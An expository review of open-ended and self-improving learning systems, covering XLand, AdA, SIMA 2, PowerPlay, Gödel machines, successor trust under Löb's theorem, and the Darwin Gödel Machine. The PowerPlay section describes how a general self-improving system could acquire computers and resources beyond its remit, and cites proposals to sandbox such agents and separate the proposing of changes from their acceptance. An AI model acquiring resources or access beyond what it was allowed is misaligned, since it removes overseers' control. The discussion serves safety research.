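Pappalardo's agents could set themselves many goals, but only about the objects in their grid worlds. CURIOUS had four modules, and MAGELLAN had 25,000 goals in its main experiment. When an agent measures its competence on a fixed set of goals, that set limits the total reward it can ever get for improving.

### The most an agent can earn

Suppose there are N goals, and the agent's competence at each lies between 0 and 1. Signed progress on each goal adds up to final competence minus initial competence, so over all the goals

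total progress = final total − starting total ≤ N − starting total

because the final total cannot exceed N. With six goals that all start at 0.1, the agent can earn at most 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. If it reaches 0.9 on every goal, it has earned 4.8 and has only 0.6 left to gain.

Discounting does not raise the limit. By the earlier identity, the discounted total is a weighted average of the agent's later competence totals, minus the starting total, and that average cannot exceed 6. About 80% of MAGELLAN's goals were impossible and could add nothing, so total progress could reach about 5,000 at most.

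An agent rewarded for its level of competence can keep earning reward forever, but with six goals it never earns more than 6 per measurement. The total reward for absolute progress has no limit, but only because the agent can keep losing and regaining the same skill.

The limit depends on the number of goals, not their difficulty. An agent starting from 0.1 on each goal would earn at most 0.9 for learning to push a cube, and the same for learning to beat every human Go player.

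### A very large goal space

DeepMind's XLand has so many possible goals that no agent could try more than a tiny fraction of them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes each task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a simulated 3D landscape of floors and ramps, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

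Each player in XLand has a goal built from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. A goal can require several relations at once, and it can also include alternatives, any of which is enough. A player earns a reward of 1 at every step on which its goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute episode.

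XLand has about 200 basic relations, and goals made of three alternatives with three relations each, which gives more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. In training, each agent completed about 50,000 steps, or roughly 55 episodes, per second. Playing every game once at that speed would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. The agent and a player that acts at random each attempted a proposed task ten times. The agent trained on the task only if:

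- it rarely achieved a high score
- it reliably did better than the random player
- the random player scored poorly

The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained in parallel, and the system periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, slightly altering the copy's thresholds. Over time, the accepted tasks involved stronger opponents and more direct competition.

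This filter measures difficulty. Stooke and colleagues point out that comparing the agent with an earlier version of itself would instead detect whether it had recently improved or got worse. Either way, the filter only selects tasks, and the agent receives no reward for progress.

### What the XLand agents could do

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each learning partly by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. The first two generations earned reward for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. Like a reward for absolute progress, this scheme rewarded change in either direction. It encouraged agents to explore but did not reward them for keeping a goal satisfied. Later generations earned the ordinary reward.

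The test set had 11,746 tasks, with worlds and games that the agents had not trained on. Scores are relative to the best available combination of reference agents, so 100% means matching them:

| Result on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The final agent earned some reward on every solvable task, though a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count. The tasks on which it earned nothing turned out to be impossible even for a person, such as making an uncooperative player pick something up. Average score is a more demanding measure, and the agent averaged 585 on 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. Since no score can exceed 900, that is at least 65% of the best possible.

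The filter mattered a great deal. In a comparison of third-generation agents, removing it reduced the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%.

Some behaviour went beyond the training tasks. The agents got better at hide and seek without training on it. In one test, an agent had to reach a higher floor in a world with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say the agent may have been looking for a ramp or may just have been moving things around because it had no better strategy.

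### Learning the rules during the test

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next agent, AdA, and a larger version of XLand with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The new tasks include rules for transforming objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. The game can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to experiment.

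AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. Its network's weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement comes from that memory. On new tasks written by people, AdA improved over a few minutes, about as fast as trained human players.

AdA's designers drew a large pool of tasks from this space in advance. They tested two ways of choosing from the pool, one similar to the original XLand filter and one based on estimated regret. Both made the agent learn faster and perform better.

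Even in this space, AdA's progress slowed long before it could have tried every possible task. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because of the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network. They put the number of task variants at 25 billion rather than 10⁴⁰, probably because they were counting the pool and not the whole space.

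### Tasks and worlds written by models

More recent agents can practise on tasks that a model invents. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent, based on a Gemini language model, that plays 3D games using the screen, keyboard and mouse. Its main training was in seven commercial games and three research environments. It learned mostly from recordings of people, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. People suggested most of these tasks, and the designers removed any that a person could not finish in time.

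SIMA 2 can then continue learning without people. One model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The designers report that the agent learned new skills this way in games it had not trained on and in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from text or images.

SIMA 2's headline result is an average over tasks in the environments used for its main training, where it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human performance. This result shows how well the agent follows instructions in those environments, not how far it can improve through tasks that a model writes.

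### Three ways to lift the limit

The limit of N minus the starting total depends on three assumptions: each score has a maximum, the list of goals is fixed, and the agent cannot change the list.

A score without a maximum removes the limit even when there is only one goal. Hou and colleagues' LPM comes close to this for predictions, because each halving of the error earns the same reward, and the error on a fully predictable event can in principle keep halving forever. XLand has a weaker version, in which the researchers compared each generation with the best agents so far during training. The standard therefore rose as the agents improved, but the reward for any one episode could not exceed 900. Similarly, in self-play, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo faced a stronger opponent each time it improved, although it would have nothing more to gain once it played perfectly.

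A generator can instead keep adding goals, and each new goal raises the limit by 1 minus the agent's competence at that goal when it is added. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, pairs each agent with its own terrain. It makes small changes to the terrains, looks for challenging new ones, and sometimes moves an agent to a different terrain. Hughes and colleagues report that these moves eventually let agents solve terrains they could not learn by training on them directly. But they expect POET to level off once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe.

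IMAGINE, a 2020 system by Cédric Colas and colleagues, uses language to add goals. A simulated partner describes what the agent has done in a virtual playroom, and the agent makes new goals by swapping words between the descriptions. After hearing about grasping a red cat and growing a blue dog, it might try to grow a red cat. Some of the new goals are impossible, and the fixed vocabulary and small set of sentence patterns limit how many it can make. POET and IMAGINE therefore expand the goal space for a while, but it remains limited. PAIRED's adversary and the XLand filter only choose from a space that already exists.

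The remaining possibility is an agent that changes its own goal space. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They encouraged it to be curious but did not assign a task. In 13 runs of 30 hours each, the agents invented their own challenges, such as crossing a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground.

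These agents earned no reward for meeting their challenges. If they had, they could have invented easy goals and collected a reward of up to 1 for each, which would have removed the limit without making them much more capable. PowerPlay, covered in the next section, does not restrict the tasks its program may add. Language models that write their own problems can stop improving.

No system discussed here has clearly escaped this limit in practice. Belikov argues that any fixed intrinsic reward can run out in this way. He suggests a growing supply of challenges, for example from competition between agents or from objectives that change as old behaviours become common.

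### What counts as open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. The products, which they call artifacts, could be game strategies or research papers. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

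- **Novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with error(t, T′) > error(t, T).
- **Learnable:** whenever t < t′ < T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T).

Suppose a student has read a laboratory's first ten papers and tries to predict the later ones. Their error might be 1 for the eleventh paper, 2 for the twentieth and 3 for the fortieth, so later papers surprise them more. If they read up to the nineteenth paper, their error for the twentieth might fall to 1, because the earlier papers help them predict it.

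A television showing random noise fails the test because, once the observer has learned how random the noise is, later noise is no more surprising than earlier noise. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because earlier channels do not help the observer predict later ones.

Under this definition, a system that can produce only a finite number of artifacts can be open-ended only for a time, because one artifact must give the observer the largest error and nothing later can exceed it. Hughes and colleagues allow for this and describe AdA as open-ended for about a month.

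But a system can meet the definition without becoming more capable. The errors could keep rising by less each time, from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on, without ever reaching 2. A system could also surprise people with ever more elaborate decorations while its other skills stayed the same. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose which features matter, so the definition tracks capability only if the observer measures it.

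### More capability or more variety

Cloos and colleagues' island agents did both. One agent tested whether throwing a block in mid-air would send it higher, found that it did, and recorded the technique. From about the fifteenth hour, the agent settled into using the same objects to lay out a different pattern every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. Another agent spent most of its time on patterns and never climbed onto a raised platform.

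After the 30 hours, the researchers gave the agents four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. The agents generally did better than others that were new to the island. Deleting an agent's notes about a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, while deleting a false belief improved its performance. So some of the self-chosen activities had produced useful knowledge, but the number of different activities would have been a poor measure of that knowledge.

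Many of XLand's games also differ in ways that require no new skill. Stooke and colleagues assume that changing an object's colour barely affects difficulty. With three colours, one goal can have up to six versions, which raises the limit on total progress even though the agent learns almost nothing extra from them. Their agent trained on about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of 10³⁷, and still did well on new ones. The games must therefore require a much smaller set of skills.

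More tasks can still help. Hughes and colleagues report that AdA could handle a wider range of new environments when it trained on more tasks or had a larger network. Extra tasks seem to help when they require something the agent cannot yet do and it has enough capacity to learn it.

### Could a few goals be enough?

One objection is that a bounded goal space can still demand very general ability. No agent could memorize how to play 10³⁷ games, so doing well across XLand requires skills that transfer between games. Even one goal can require great skill. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go, and it became better than any human player.

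This is right about how much ability a goal space can require, but an agent still has no incentive to improve once it succeeds at all its goals every time. The incentive is already weak near that point, since improving from 99% to 100% success earns a reward of only 0.01, however much extra ability it takes.

AlphaGo was also strong only at Go, and it had weaknesses even there. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers later beat reimplementations of its successor, AlphaZero, with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can keep producing new and learnable strategies without handling every situation in its own game well.

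A hard goal can also leave early progress unrewarded. If an agent's only goal is to beat the world's best Go player, its success rate stays at zero through years of improvement, and so does its reward for progress. Self-play avoids this by providing opponents at the agent's level, which in effect adds many easier goals on the way to the hard one.

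## PowerPlay, a program that must always add a skill

PowerPlay is a program whose only objective is to become able to do more. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes how it continually searches for a task it cannot yet do, together with a change to itself that makes the task possible. Its tasks need not come from a fixed goal space like XLand's, which would limit how much it could gain. In the most general version, they can include anything a computer could describe and check.

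### Inventing a task and learning it together

The part of PowerPlay that carries out tasks is the solver, which can be ordinary software or a neural network. A separate search procedure tries out small programs, or candidates. Each candidate has limited time to do three jobs:

1. Invent a task, including a test that recognizes a solution.
2. Modify a copy of the solver.
3. Demonstrate that the old solver fails the task, while the modified solver succeeds at it and at every earlier task.

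If a candidate succeeds, PowerPlay replaces the old solver with the candidate's modified one, adds the task to the list, and starts the search again. Otherwise it undoes the changes and tries another candidate. After i rounds, solver sᵢ can do all the tasks from T₁ to Tᵢ, including Tᵢ, which its predecessor sᵢ₋₁ could not do.

PowerPlay discards every change to the solver that fails the test, so the incentive to improve comes from the search procedure. The solver receives no reward for improving. Cloos and colleagues accordingly group PowerPlay with systems in which an engineered signal or generator still defines progress. Schmidhuber also suggests making the search one of the solver's tasks, so that the solver proposes its own next task and modification. The solver would then work on its own improvement, but only because PowerPlay had set it that task.

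PowerPlay can still run out of improvements if the solver has limited memory. No version of the solver can appear twice, because each later version can do a task that the earlier one failed. A solver stored in n bits has 2ⁿ possible versions, so PowerPlay can add at most 2ⁿ − 1 tasks. This limit is seven tasks for a 3-bit solver, but with a few hundred bits it is far more than any computer could reach.

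The third job may take the most time, since the list of earlier tasks keeps growing. Schmidhuber describes several ways to avoid retesting all of them. A candidate can search for a mathematical proof that the old skills still work, as in the Gödel machine. PowerPlay can also record which parts of the solver each task uses, and retest only the tasks that use a part the candidate changed. Or it can freeze the old code and allow only additions.

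In an unpredictable environment, PowerPlay cannot recreate the original situation, so it checks for forgetting by replaying the recorded inputs and confirming that the solver responds with the same actions. This guarantees that a robot that learned to pick up a cup will keep the same movements, but not that they will reach the cup if someone moves it. PowerPlay treats picking up the cup from the new position as a different task. Looser versions test the solver in repeated real trials, or accept a small probability of forgetting.

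### Why the cheapest pair wins

There are usually many tasks the solver could learn next. PowerPlay takes the first valid pair of task and modification it finds, so the search order determines what the solver learns.

One version gives shorter candidates more time. A candidate of L bits gets a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the current time limit, and the limit doubles until some candidate succeeds. A candidate therefore finishes when the limit reaches roughly

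steps needed × 2ᴸ

where the steps include inventing the task, changing the solver and checking the result. One extra bit costs as much as doubling the number of steps.

Suppose the solver starts with no skills and its tasks involve numbers and lists. The search might go as follows, with invented costs:

| Round | Candidate | Bits | Steps | Steps × 2ᴸ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
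| 1 | Double any number | 4 | 10 | 160 | Accepted |
| 1 | Sort a list | 7 | 40 | 5,120 | Valid, but too expensive |
| 2 | Double the number 7 | 3 | 6 | 48 | Fails: the solver can already do it |
| 2 | Multiply by 4, by doubling twice | 3 | 16 | 128 | Accepted |
| 3 | Halve a number, by overwriting the doubling code | 3 | 12 | 96 | Fails: the solver can no longer double |
| 3 | Multiply by 4 in one operation instead of two | 5 | 14 | 448 | Accepted |
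| 3 | Sort a list | 7 | 40 | 5,120 | Valid, but too expensive |

Multiplying by 4 takes little search in the second round because it reuses the doubling code. But the solver may not learn to sort for a long time, because it could go on to multiply by 8, 16 and 32, each a new task that takes much less search than sorting. If it found a general rule for multiplying by any power of 2, those tasks would no longer count as new, and PowerPlay would have to find a different kind of task.

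### Faster and smaller solutions count too

The third round of the example adds no new kind of result, but PowerPlay accepts it because a task can include limits on running time and solver size. "Multiply by 4 in one operation" is therefore a different task from "multiply by 4 in two operations". Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving, since otherwise PowerPlay could make an endless series of tiny speedups.

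Schmidhuber expects compression to make the solver more general, because one short piece of code has to do several jobs. PowerPlay then searches for new tasks that this code cannot handle. It needs no separate rule for balancing compression against new tasks, because it accepts the first valid change it finds.

Without pressure to reuse code, PowerPlay could meet its objective trivially. Schmidhuber describes a simple setup in which the solver runs a separate piece of new code for each task number, and any output that no earlier task produced counts as a new goal. The solver keeps its old skills because their code never changes. PowerPlay could add tasks this way until it ran out of storage, and the solver would be a growing list of unrelated answers. Schmidhuber expects most practical solvers to start reusing code well before their storage is full, because reuse often makes a new task easier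 to find. That seems plausible, but it depends on which kinds of tasks and solvers the designer allows.

The strict rule against forgetting can also block useful changes. The 2013 journal version, *PowerPlay*, describes a milder rule that lets some old solutions slow down, provided total running time does not increase. A second variant of the algorithm goes further and allows forgetting if the solver improves overall. One way to measure this is

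cost = size of solver + α × Σ(time − reward)

where the sum covers every task so far and α sets how much time matters compared with size. A task the solver cannot do counts as taking the maximum time and earns no reward. PowerPlay accepts a change if it lowers the cost by more than a set minimum.

Suppose α is 1, the maximum time is 100 steps and the reward for each task is 120. A new skill that takes 20 steps changes that task's contribution from 100 to −100, which lowers the cost by 200. Forgetting an old skill that took 90 steps changes its contribution from −30 to 100, which raises the cost by 130. If the solver stays the same size, the two changes together lower the cost by 70, so PowerPlay can accept them.

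PowerPlay would reject the reverse exchange, because it would raise the cost by 70. This variant therefore avoids the cycles of forgetting and relearning that a reward for absolute progress can encourage. Users can also add their own tasks with larger rewards, so that forgetting those skills raises the cost more.

### What the first programs learned

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) tried the idea on two small neural networks in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY*. They described both experiments as using the cost-based variant, but still required every new skill to leave the earlier ones intact.

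The first network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. A candidate could try to simplify the network by shrinking its weights, which took about half the search time. Or it could pick a point and require the opposite of the network's current label. The network then had to learn that label without changing its answer for any earlier point.

The boundary between the two labels started out arbitrary, and simplification soon made it a straight line. After a few more tasks it began to curve, and it became more complicated as the list grew. A straight line eventually fails because it cannot separate some sets of labels, such as two opposite corners labelled 1 and the other two labelled 0.

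The network became able to meet more complicated demands, but it had nothing to discover about the square, because the labels were correct only by PowerPlay's choice.

The second experiment used a recurrent network, in which signals can loop back and provide a memory. It had 80 neurons for internal computation, arranged in groups of four, with at most one neuron active in each group at a time. Schmidhuber had designed this type of network partly for PowerPlay and described it in *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (2012). The network stops when a "halt" neuron becomes active, and each connection has a list of the tasks that use it, which reduces retesting.

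This network controlled a window of 81 by 81 pixels that moved over a photograph of the Swiss city of Lugano. It saw the centre of the window in more detail than the edges, and could move the window in four directions in steps of 1 to 81 pixels. In eight hours on a standard PC, it learned 67 new sequences of actions, some as long as 27 steps.

These skills were modest. To invent a task, PowerPlay gave the network a new set of input numbers and checked whether it halted within the time allowed. If it did not, PowerPlay randomly changed a few connection weights until the network halted and could still reproduce its earlier results. Whatever internal state the network halted in became the goal of the new task, so the network never had to find anything in particular in the photograph.

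PowerPlay accepted 340 tasks in that run, and the other 273 were compressions. Over time, old skills generally used fewer connections and fewer interactions with the environment, although some temporarily needed more.

The network also learned new skills mostly by reusing its existing weights. A typical task used about 600 of its 1,120 connections, but learning a new skill changed only 2.9 weights on average. PowerPlay tried changing a random number of weights, from 1 to 15, so the low average shows that smaller changes were more likely to succeed. They affect fewer old tasks, so they take less time to check. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the search for a new skill need not slow down in proportion to the number of old ones. Their plots of how many weights changed support this mechanism, but they don't show how long each search took.

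New skills became rarer relative to compressions, falling from 50 of the first 227 accepted tasks (22%) to 17 of the remaining 113 (15%). This fits Schmidhuber's expectation that it gets harder to find new tasks without forgetting old ones, which he compares to people finding it harder to learn truly new behaviour after early childhood. But the difference is small and comes from a single run.

### Do self-made tasks help with other tasks?

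The network received no outside tasks in either experiment. Srivastava and colleagues hypothesized that a system that had run PowerPlay for a while would learn many user-provided tasks faster, but they left testing this for later work.

Schmidhuber describes two ways to use the solver's skills on outside tasks. A user can insert such a task into PowerPlay's own sequence, which might also steer later self-made tasks in a useful direction. Or the user can copy the solver and train the copy on the outside task, without requiring it to keep its old skills. He expects the second method to be much faster than starting from scratch if knowledge from the old skills applies to the new task.

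He also acknowledges that self-made tasks will not help with some outside tasks and may even slow the search. In the earlier example, knowing how to multiply by 2 and 4 would not help the solver sort a list. If sorting joined the main sequence, every change would have to preserve the multiplication skills. A copy would avoid that restriction, but its search could still waste time trying to reuse irrelevant code.

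He also acknowledges that PowerPlay is greedy. Unlike Xiang and Gershman's planner, it picks the improvement that takes the least computation now, even if one that takes more would make later tasks much easier. Many easy tasks can therefore delay a hard one.

Schmidhuber replies that the easy tasks should soon run out, because a solver with limited capacity must generalize, and each generalization makes many untried tasks solvable. This works in the example if the solver finds the general rule for powers of 2. But nothing guarantees that it will find the rule soon, or that the next easiest task will be more useful.

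A related system provides some evidence that self-made problems can help with an external goal. In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) trained a controller to invent experiments with yes-or-no results. The controller earned a reward when a second network predicted the result wrongly. The experiments moved an agent through a force field containing a goal worth 100 points, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step.

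Across 30 runs, these experiments reached the goal more often per step than random ones. Without the reward for surprise, the agent usually failed to reach it at all. But the system had no rule against forgetting, and the experiments helped by exploring more effectively. The study did not test whether a store of old skills speeds up learning a new task, the benefit Schmidhuber hopes PowerPlay will bring.

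As the predictor improved, the controller ran longer experiments despite the penalty for each step, but surprising the predictor still became harder. In a second setup, where experiments were pure computations, the reward for information gained declined steadily after a short initial phase.

Some later language-model systems also train on problems they set themselves. *Absolute Zero* cites PowerPlay as earlier work, and *SCOPE* (2026) reports gains of up to 13.8 points on short question answering after training only on self-made, open-ended tasks. But *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that tasks a model solves equally often can differ in how much they help with a target task. PowerPlay's measure of how hard a task is to add has a similar weakness, because a task can be easy to add without helping with anything else.

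### Schmidhuber's caution about a general version

Schmidhuber warned against releasing a general version of PowerPlay in an uncontrolled setting. His example was a network of computers on the internet, possibly able to control physical devices and acquire more computing power and other resources. Such a system would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, and its curiosity might sometimes conflict with what people want and might also harm the system itself. He compared its drive to increase its problem-solving ability to the way many people seek more power once they have met their basic needs.

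The comparison partly fits PowerPlay, which keeps searching for new skills even when it has enough for some other purpose. But people who seek power usually plan ahead, and PowerPlay does not. Suppose one candidate can add a skill in 60 seconds, while another of the same length would take 50 seconds to get access to more processors and then 20 seconds to add the skill. PowerPlay would choose the first, even if the extra processors would speed up every later search. That speedup would give the agent in Omohundro's argument good reason to choose the second.

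PowerPlay could still acquire resources without planning to. If getting the processors took only 5 seconds, the second candidate would win. Gaining access to another computer could also be a task PowerPlay sets itself, since the general version does not distinguish it from learning to sort a list. Once that skill had been added, the strict rule against forgetting would preserve it.

PowerPlay's test protects old skills but does not check whether a new one is harmful. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, recommend broader checks in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They argue that designers should treat a self-improving agent as untrusted code running in a protected environment, and test what each change does and which tools it may use before making it permanent. They also warn against letting the same agent both propose and accept changes. PowerPlay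 only partly separates these roles, because each candidate invents the new task on which PowerPlay will judge it.

The 2012 experiments provide little evidence about how serious the danger is. The larger network could only move a window over one photograph and had no way to acquire resources. It kept adding skills that nobody had asked for, but PowerPlay requires that, and the skills were very simple.

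One reason to expect only simple skills is that longer candidates get very little search time. Each extra bit halves a candidate's share, so a candidate 50 bits longer gets about a million billion times less. A general version could in principle invent almost any task, but it would rarely reach complicated ones. Ren and colleagues note that earlier self-improving systems had to search through huge numbers of low-level changes to code or weights, and that language models greatly reduce this search. If a language model proposed the candidates, PowerPlay's objective would stay the same, but it would reach the tasks Schmidhuber worried about much more easily.

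## The Gödel machine and the coding agents named after it

PowerPlay keeps adding skills whether or not anyone needs them. Eight years earlier, in *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change serves a goal its user has set. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. Several recent coding agents are named after the Gödel machine, but they test their changes instead of proving anything about them.

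### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial code
- whatever the designers know about the environment
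- the rewards, and the costs of acting and computing
- the utility function, which states the user's goal

The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, just as a program can print its own text. Its utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

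utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the current code and searching on

The rewrite can replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the replacement is better by the standard of the old one.

Continuing to search could lead to other rewrites, so the right-hand side already includes the value of everything the current searcher would find later. This leads almost immediately to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, that any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The machine therefore cannot get stuck by accepting a small improvement that rules out a larger one it would have found.

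The theorem assumes that the user can express the goal formally and that the axioms are consistent. In practice the axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms that misdescribe the environment could support a proof that a harmful rewrite is useful. A rewrite is also optimal only relative to the initial proof searcher, since a better one may exist that the searcher would never find or whose value cannot be proved from the axioms. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and replies that people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either.

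That reply overlooks that people often adopt improvements based on experience. The theorem mainly describes how much the machine must prove before it acts, and it gives little reason to expect that the machine will often find such proofs.

### Improvements it should decline

Suppose a Gödel machine controls a robot that receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting parcels. One possible rewrite would take 100 steps to install, with no reward during that time, and would then raise the reward to 1.2 per step. Assume for now that the searcher will find no other useful rewrite.

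With 1,000 steps left, the rewrite is worth 900 × 1.2 = 1,080, compared with 1,000 for carrying on, so the machine should accept it. With 500 steps left, the rewrite is worth 400 × 1.2 = 480, compared with 500, so the machine should decline it, even though it would make the machine better at sorting. The break-even point is 600 steps.

A second reason to decline a rewrite is that waiting would lead to a better one. Suppose that 1,000 steps remain and the rewrite would delete the proof searcher. If kept, the searcher would find a different rewrite after 50 steps, which also takes 100 steps to install but raises the reward to 1.5 per step. Waiting is then worth 50 + 850 × 1.5 = 1,325, compared with 1,080 for rewriting now. The machine will decline even without knowing about the better rewrite, because the inequality it must prove before rewriting is false, and true axioms cannot prove a false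 statement.

The machine would also not learn chess if learning it took even one step and chess never helped with parcels. Xiang and Gershman's planner similarly stopped practising once practice was no longer worthwhile. PowerPlay, by contrast, would accept chess as readily as any other new skill that took the same amount of search.

Schmidhuber gives a more extreme case, in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, much as Bostrom's sea squirt digests part of its brain. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that will run for 100 years spends the first 10 building faster hardware because it has a hard problem to solve. The same rule produces both results, so the machine improves itself only as a means to its goal, unless the user supplies a utility function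 that rewards competence itself.

### Trusting a successor

A rewritten machine may rewrite itself again, so the original has to judge a series of successors. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this as an agent "tiling" itself, like a repeating pattern, and raises the question of how the original can trust later versions to keep similar goals. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified an obstacle for agents that rely on proof.

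Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action will serve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves to be good really is good. Because the two share their axioms, the agent has to prove that anything provable from its own axioms is true.

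Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If a sufficiently powerful set of axioms proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X. An agent that could prove this sentence for every X could therefore prove every X, including 0 = 1. An agent can still approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

A Gödel machine faces this problem whenever a rewrite leaves it with a proof searcher. Löb's theorem blocks it from concluding that later rewrites will be useful on the grounds that the searcher will have proved them useful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent cannot affirm the soundness even of the reasoning it used before modifying itself, so keeping the old searcher doesn't help.

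Schmidhuber responds to worries about destructive later changes by requiring the machine to first prove that the present change is useful for all the changes that follow from it. This is the right requirement, but it doesn't explain how the machine would find the proof. Limited changes look more promising. In one of his examples, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher, and it can show that the change is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or not making it.

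Researchers have tried to avoid the obstacle in several ways. *Paradoxes of rational agency* discusses limiting the machine to rewriting certain parts of its code, and letting the second agent only suggest proofs, which the first agent checks before acting. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents, each able to justify activating the next, while keeping the agents' power to prove things at or above a chosen level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of reasoning. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that remain consistent.

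A more sceptical reply is that agents don't need proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world still rests on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Stuart Armstrong had noted that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch first results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

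Even with the logical obstacle removed, a harder version of the problem remains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this version, in which an agent must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself and still trustworthy. Salib's argument that an AI may fear its own successor depends on the same difficulty.

### Tests instead of proofs

Schmidhuber had already used a cruder method in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself, then undid any changes not followed by a lasting rise in its rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also evaluates changes by their results, but it keeps many versions of its program at once.

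Their programs are coding agents. Each consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives the model its prompts, tools and working procedure. The agents rewrite only the scaffold, and the language model stays fixed. The first agent could run commands and edit files, but little else. From there, the system repeats a cycle:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Have a separate language model read the record of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
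3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the resulting child on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, while one that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047. Weak agents therefore remain available as starting points. In the best agent's lineage, scores fell twice from parent to child before rising again.

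Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. They also tested versions with parts of the method removed. These are the best scores, measured on subsets of each benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
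| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full set of Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

In the third row, the most important for self-improvement, the starting agent made every change and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11. The archive mattered more, since almost all the gains disappeared without it. The SWE-bench result comes from only one run, though three runs on Polyglot gave similar results to one another. The SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without self-improvement.

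Some of the gains carried over to other benchmarks and language models. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, while the one developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. When Zhang and colleagues switched the Polyglot agent to either of two Claude models, it scored only about one point higher than the starting agent. The useful changes included viewing selected lines of a file, replacing a specific piece of text, and making several attempts before choosing the best.

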